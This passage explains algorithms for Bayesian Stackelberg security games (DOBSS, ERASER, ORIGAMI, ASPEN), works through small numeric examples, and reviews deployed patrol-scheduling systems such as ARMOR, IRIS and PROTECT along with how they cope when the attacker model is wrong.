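Police may not know whether they face a well-funded group or an amateur. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader knows only how likely each type of follower is. The method that uses one linear program per follower response then needs one for every combination of the types' responses.

The guard from the first section protects a bank with probability p and a shop otherwise. The attacker there prefers the bank while p is below 2/3. Suppose this attacker comes one time in ten. Otherwise the guard faces a second type, who gets 3 from an unguarded shop, 1 from an unguarded bank and −1 when caught, and who switches from the bank to the shop at p = 1/3. As before, the guard expects 6p − 5 from an attack on the bank and 1 − 2p from one on the shop. There are four combinations:

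- Both types attack the bank. This requires p ≤ 1/3, and the guard gets at most −3.
- The first type attacks the bank and the second the shop. The guard expects 0.4 − 1.2p for p between 1/3 and 2/3, so the best choice is p = 1/3, with a payoff of 0.
- Both types attack the shop. This requires p ≥ 2/3, and the guard gets at most −1/3.
- The first type attacks the shop and the second the bank, which no value of p allows.

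The guard therefore chooses p = 1/3. With 14 types and four targets there would be 4¹⁴ combinations, about 268 million.

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, replaced all these programs with a single one, which they called DOBSS. For each type and target, a variable q is 1 if that type attacks that target and 0 if not. Another variable, a, stands for the type's best payoff. For each target, DOBSS requires

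0 ≤ a − (the type's expected payoff from the target) ≤ (1 − q) · M,

where M is a very large number. If q = 1, the two inequalities force the target's payoff to equal a, so the type really is choosing a best response. If q = 0, the right-hand inequality has no effect.

The leader's payoff contains products of q and the leader's probabilities. Since q is 0 or 1, DOBSS can replace each product with a new variable and a few linear constraints. It doesn't need to enumerate combinations of responses, because each type responds independently and the leader's payoff is a weighted sum over types. With fourteen types and four targets, it needs 56 zero-one variables.

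The solver first lets the zero-one variables take any value between zero and one, which gives an upper bound on the leader's payoff. It then fixes the variables one at a time and drops every branch whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far. The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case this search visits every combination.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on random games in which a security robot patrols two of several houses and a robber picks one. With two houses and 14 robber types, DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds, while the older method, which solves one program per combination, took about 1,000 seconds. With three houses, the older method could not solve games with more than seven types within 30 minutes, but DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under ten seconds. With seven houses, DOBSS hit the 30-minute cutoff on almost all games with more than eight types.

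### Coverage instead of placements: ERASER

DOBSS still has variables for every pure strategy of the leader. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) found in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* that, with five guards, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on 20 targets and ran out of memory on larger games. Their algorithm ERASER took 0.002 seconds on the same games.

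ERASER works with the coverage probabilities c(t), which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most the number of guards. One zero-one variable per target marks the attacker's choice, and the same pair of inequalities as in DOBSS makes that choice a best response. If the guards are identical and can go anywhere, each corner of the set of allowed coverages is an actual placement of guards, so every coverage that ERASER returns comes from some lottery over placements.

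With 3,000 targets and 25 guards there are more than 10⁶⁰ placements. ERASER solved games of this size in 13.3 minutes on average.

With one attacker type, ERASER could avoid zero-one variables by solving one linear program per target, which takes polynomial time. The older method also takes polynomial time when the game has few placements. In tests by Jain, Tsai and colleagues (*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning*, 2010), the older method was faster than DOBSS until there were several attacker types. They used ERASER-C, an extension of ERASER.

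| Game | ERASER-C | DOBSS | One linear program per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 targets, 1 guard, 1 type | 0.67 seconds | 13.8 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| 15 targets, 5 guards, 1 type | 0.04 seconds | 11.7 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| 10 targets, 1 guard, 4 types | 0.24 seconds | 0.52 seconds | 5,138 seconds |

### How the attacker's indifference fixes the coverage: ORIGAMI

If guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, the defender's best strategy can be computed without optimization software. Kiekintveld and colleagues' ORIGAMI algorithm does this by spreading the guards so that as many targets as possible are equally attractive to the attacker.

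| Target | Attacker's payoff, unguarded | Attacker's payoff, guarded | Defender's payoff, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| **B** | 7 | −3 | −8 |
| **C** | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| **D** | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Without a guard, the attacker hits A. ORIGAMI brings in the other targets in order of their unguarded payoff:

1. Covering A with probability 0.2 lowers its value to the attacker from 9 to 7, the value of B.
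2. Covering A with probability 0.5 and B with 0.3 lowers both to 4, the value of C. This uses 0.8 of the guard's time.
3. Lowering all three to 2, the value of D, would take 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.6 guards, so D stays uncovered.
4. The remaining 0.2 goes to A, B and C. Lowering all three values by 1 takes 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4, so 0.2 lowers them by 0.5.

The final coverage is 0.55 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.10 for C, and the attacker expects 3.5 from each. In general, if a target is worth u to the attacker when unguarded and g when guarded, a coverage of (u − x)/(u − g) lowers its expected value to x.

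The defender's payoffs do not affect these probabilities and matter only for breaking the tie. Under the usual convention, the attacker chooses C, where the defender expects −2.7, instead of A (−4.5) or B (−5.2). The defender cannot improve on this, because extra coverage for C would have to come from A or B, and the attacker would then go there. In games with more guards, ORIGAMI also stops when a target reaches full coverage, because the attacker's payoff there cannot fall further.

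ORIGAMI solved the games with 3,000 targets in seconds, and a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 guards took 1.51 hours. The ellipsoid method's running-time bound for a million variables was 175 million years, but that method is general, while ORIGAMI is a formula that needs no search.

### Tours of several flights: ERASER-C and ASPEN

Air marshals fly tours and must return home, so they cannot cover an arbitrary set of flights. ERASER-C adds a variable for the probability of each tour and a limit on the marshals based in each city. A flight's coverage is the sum of the probabilities of the tours that include it.

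These constraints can allow coverage that no mix of rosters achieves. Jain, Kardeş and colleagues give an example in *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* with five flights and three marshals. The tours pair flights 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 1, and no flight may carry two marshals. ERASER-C can give every tour a probability of 1/2, which uses 2.5 marshals and seems to cover every flight with certainty. But any two tours without a shared flight leave only one flight uncovered, so no tour is left for the third marshal. Each roster therefore covers at most four flights, and the best equal coverage is 0.8 per flight. The defender's expected payoff is −0.2, not the 1 that ERASER-C computes.

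The missing constraint is that the five tour probabilities add up to at most 2. Larger odd cycles of tours need similar constraints, and there can be exponentially many. When each tour has two flights, a matching algorithm can find violated constraints, so the ellipsoid method is guaranteed to solve the problem in polynomial time. On international routes, each tour has one departure and one return flight, so no odd cycles exist and ERASER-C is correct. Domestic tours often have more than two flights, which makes the problem NP-hard.

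ASPEN, the algorithm of Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, works with rosters that each assign tours to all marshals. With 100 flights, tours of three flights and ten marshals, there can be about 10⁴³ combinations. To avoid listing them all, ASPEN uses branch and price, which combines a search over the attacker's choices with column generation. For a given attacked flight, the dual solution of the restricted program gives a value to covering each flight. ASPEN then finds the roster that would most improve the program under these values. It does this by representing each tour as a path through a network and each marshal as a unit of flow, with an extra constraint that no flight carries two marshals.

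ASPEN does not run this procedure for every flight. It first uses a relaxed version of ORIGAMI, which ignores most of the rules about tours, to compute an upper bound for each flight on the defender's payoff if that flight is attacked. It then runs the procedure on flights in descending order of these bounds, and stops when its best solution so far is at least as good as the next bound.

With 200 flights, 1,000 tours of five flights each and ten marshals, there were up to 2.6 × 10²³ possible rosters, of which ASPEN generated 941 on average. ASPEN's runs with 1,000 tours took less than 8,000 seconds. On two-flight tours, where ERASER-C is correct, ASPEN was up to six times as fast, counting the time needed to turn ERASER-C's coverage into rosters.

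### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Los Angeles International Airport was the first to use one of these algorithms. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes ARMOR, a program that chose the roads for vehicle checkpoints from August 2007 and the terminals for bomb-sniffing dogs from November 2007. ARMOR originally used DOBSS, in a model that had several attacker types and treated every combination of checkpoints as a pure strategy. By 2010 it used ERASER-C and an open-source solver.

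ARMOR solved a separate small game for each time slot. Kiekintveld and colleagues measured 0.94 seconds for DOBSS and 0.23 seconds for ERASER on a game with six dog teams and eight terminals. Police officers could force or forbid a checkpoint, but Jain, Tsai and colleagues report that the officers chose not to change the schedules.

By January 2009, police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR. They found 30 drug offenses at checkpoints in 2008, compared with four in the 15 months before ARMOR. The number of checkpoints varied over this period, so Jain, Tsai and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions. Drug offenses also differ from the attacks that the game models. In an outside review, transport security experts called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defenses.

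A controlled trial would have had to alternate between old and new schedules for months while traffic, politics and the number of attackers stayed the same. Attackers who watched the alternation would also have behaved differently from attackers who saw only one method. The developers therefore relied on simulations. In four games based on airport data, three dog teams scheduled by ERASER-C had an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams placed uniformly at random had −1.47. Both figures assume that the model describes the attacker correctly, and no schedule can do better in a model than one that is optimal in it. The simulations therefore measure how much worse uniform placement is under the model, without testing the model itself.

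### IRIS for the Federal Air Marshals

The Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS, which used ERASER-C, in a pilot program for international flights in October 2009. Each marshal belongs to a home office and can fly only tours that start there. In tests by Jain, Tsai and colleagues with real flights and invented payoffs, the largest game covered one week with 2,571 flights and 2,416 tours. Solving each game took less than 15 minutes, even with 500 marshals.

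The payoffs were a harder problem for the users than the computation. Each flight needs four payoffs, or 10,284 in all. IRIS computed them from attributes of the flights, so users had to enter only 114 values. The air marshals evaluated the system internally and found that it met their requirements, but disclosed no details.

An ellipsoid-based scheduler would probably have been too slow for the largest game. With one variable per tour and R/r = 10⁶, the bound for one attacked flight is about 160 million cuts, which would take 52 hours of matrix updates at ten billion operations per second. At that rate, all 2,571 flights would take 15 years. For the eight terminals at Los Angeles, the bound is only about 2,000 cuts per linear program, which would take a fraction of a second. ARMOR's success there therefore does not show that a polynomial-time method would have failed.

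### PROTECT for the Coast Guard

PROTECT has scheduled Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since 2011. According to Defense Media Network, the Coast Guard chose Boston for its relatively simple geography and mix of important sites. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) write in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* that the Coast Guard called the deployment a success.

A patrol boat visits several areas in turn and chooses an activity in each, so there are many possible patrols. PROTECT merges patrols that give the same protection and drops those that are worse than another patrol. It then computes probabilities for the rest against an attacker who makes mistakes. This problem is nonlinear, so the solver approximates its curves with straight segments. The developers compared the patrols with those the Coast Guard had planned by hand, and a team of mock attackers assessed the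 port's defenses before and after the switch to PROTECT. This is more direct evidence than a simulation, though it rests on the judgment of a few people.

### Later systems and current use

The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (2013) reports that PROTECT had reached Los Angeles and Long Beach by February 2013. The Transportation Security Administration tested a related program, GUARDS, at the Pittsburgh and Los Angeles airports. Rangers tested PAWS, which plans patrols against poachers, in Uganda in 2014 and later used it regularly in Southeast Asia. The accounts of ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT date from 2008 to 2013 and do not show whether the agencies still use these systems in 2026.

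Exact algorithms did not scale to the full air marshal problem. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) puts the limit of the best exact solver at 200 flights, while about 3,500 international flights leave the United States every day. ASPEN's tests with longer tours were also that size, 200 flights. For the related problem of assigning airport screening to passengers, the limit was 110 flights an hour, half of what Atlanta's airport handles. The paper proposes approximation for zero-sum games rather than a faster exact method.

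### When the model is wrong

Security experts can only estimate terrorists' payoffs, and the example with four targets shows that a small error in these estimates can make the defender's expected payoff much worse. ORIGAMI's solution leaves the attacker indifferent between A, B and C and assumes an attack on C. If A is really worth 9.01 to the attacker instead of 9, the attacker chooses A, and the defender expects −4.5 instead of −2.7. A more precise solver would not help, because the exact solution has the same weakness.

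One remedy is for the defender to give up some payoff for a margin of safety, by assuming that the attacker may choose any target whose value is within 0.5 of the best and planning for the choice that is worst for the defender. Coverage of 0.575 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.05 for C makes C worth 3.75 to the attacker and A and B worth 3.25 each. The defender then expects −2.85, and keeps this payoff even if A is worth 9.5.

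PROTECT uses a behavioral model called quantal response, in which the attacker chooses each target with probability proportional to e^(λ·U). Here U is the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it. If λ is zero, the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows, it approaches a perfect best response. The table compares three ways of covering the four targets, and its last column uses λ = 1.

| Coverage of A, B, C, D | Payoffs as estimated | A worth 9.5 to the attacker | Quantal response |
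|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10, 0 (ORIGAMI) | −2.7 | −4.5 | −3.9 |
| 0.575, 0.375, 0.05, 0 | −2.85 | −2.85 | −3.6 |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0, 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.4 |

ORIGAMI's coverage is the best of the three only if the model is exactly right. The other two lose at most 0.3 in that case and gain up to 1.65 when A is worth more than estimated.

The margin protects the defender only if the errors stay within it, and λ has to be estimated. Poachers leave enough snares to fit a model of their behavior, but attacks on airports and ports are too rare to fit one. The ARMOR team tested its methods on people who played the attacker in a laboratory. The schedules generally did well, although the players' choices had predictable patterns that a defender could exploit further.

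Robust and behavioral models also make games harder to solve. Quantal response makes the defender's problem nonlinear. Another approach samples many possible payoffs and observation errors and treats each sample as a separate attacker type, which produces the NP-hard problem that DOBSS addresses. A faster solver can then handle more samples, which improves the model rather than the numerical precision of the solution.
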